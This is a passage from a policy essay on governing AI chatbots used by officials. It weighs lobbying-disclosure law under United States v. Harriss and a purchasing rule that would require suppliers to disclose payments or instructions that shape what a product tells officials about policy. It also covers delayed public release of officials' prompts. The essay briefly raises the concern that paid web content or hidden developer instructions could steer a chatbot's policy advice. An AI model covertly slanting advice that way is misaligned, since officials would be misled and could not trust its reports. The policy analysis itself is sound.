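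The Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), but only after reading it as limited to direct communication with members of Congress. A disclosure rule for paid automated emails to legislators would be close to what the Court accepted, and much closer than a rule for web pages that might influence a chatbot. A purchasing rule would be simpler for a developer's chatbot that advises on AI regulation. The government could buy only from suppliers that disclose any payments or instructions affecting what the product tells officials about policy. This would not restrict what anyone says to the public.

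Keeping officials' prompts also has drawbacks. The administration argued in court that keeping all presidential records burdens the White House and may discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). A leader who expects her prompts to be published may stop asking AI for the best case against her own policy. The Presidential Records Act reduces this problem by delaying public access until at least five years after a president leaves office, and up to 12 years for confidential advice. A similar delay for prompts would preserve evidence for investigators while giving leaders some privacy to make up their minds.
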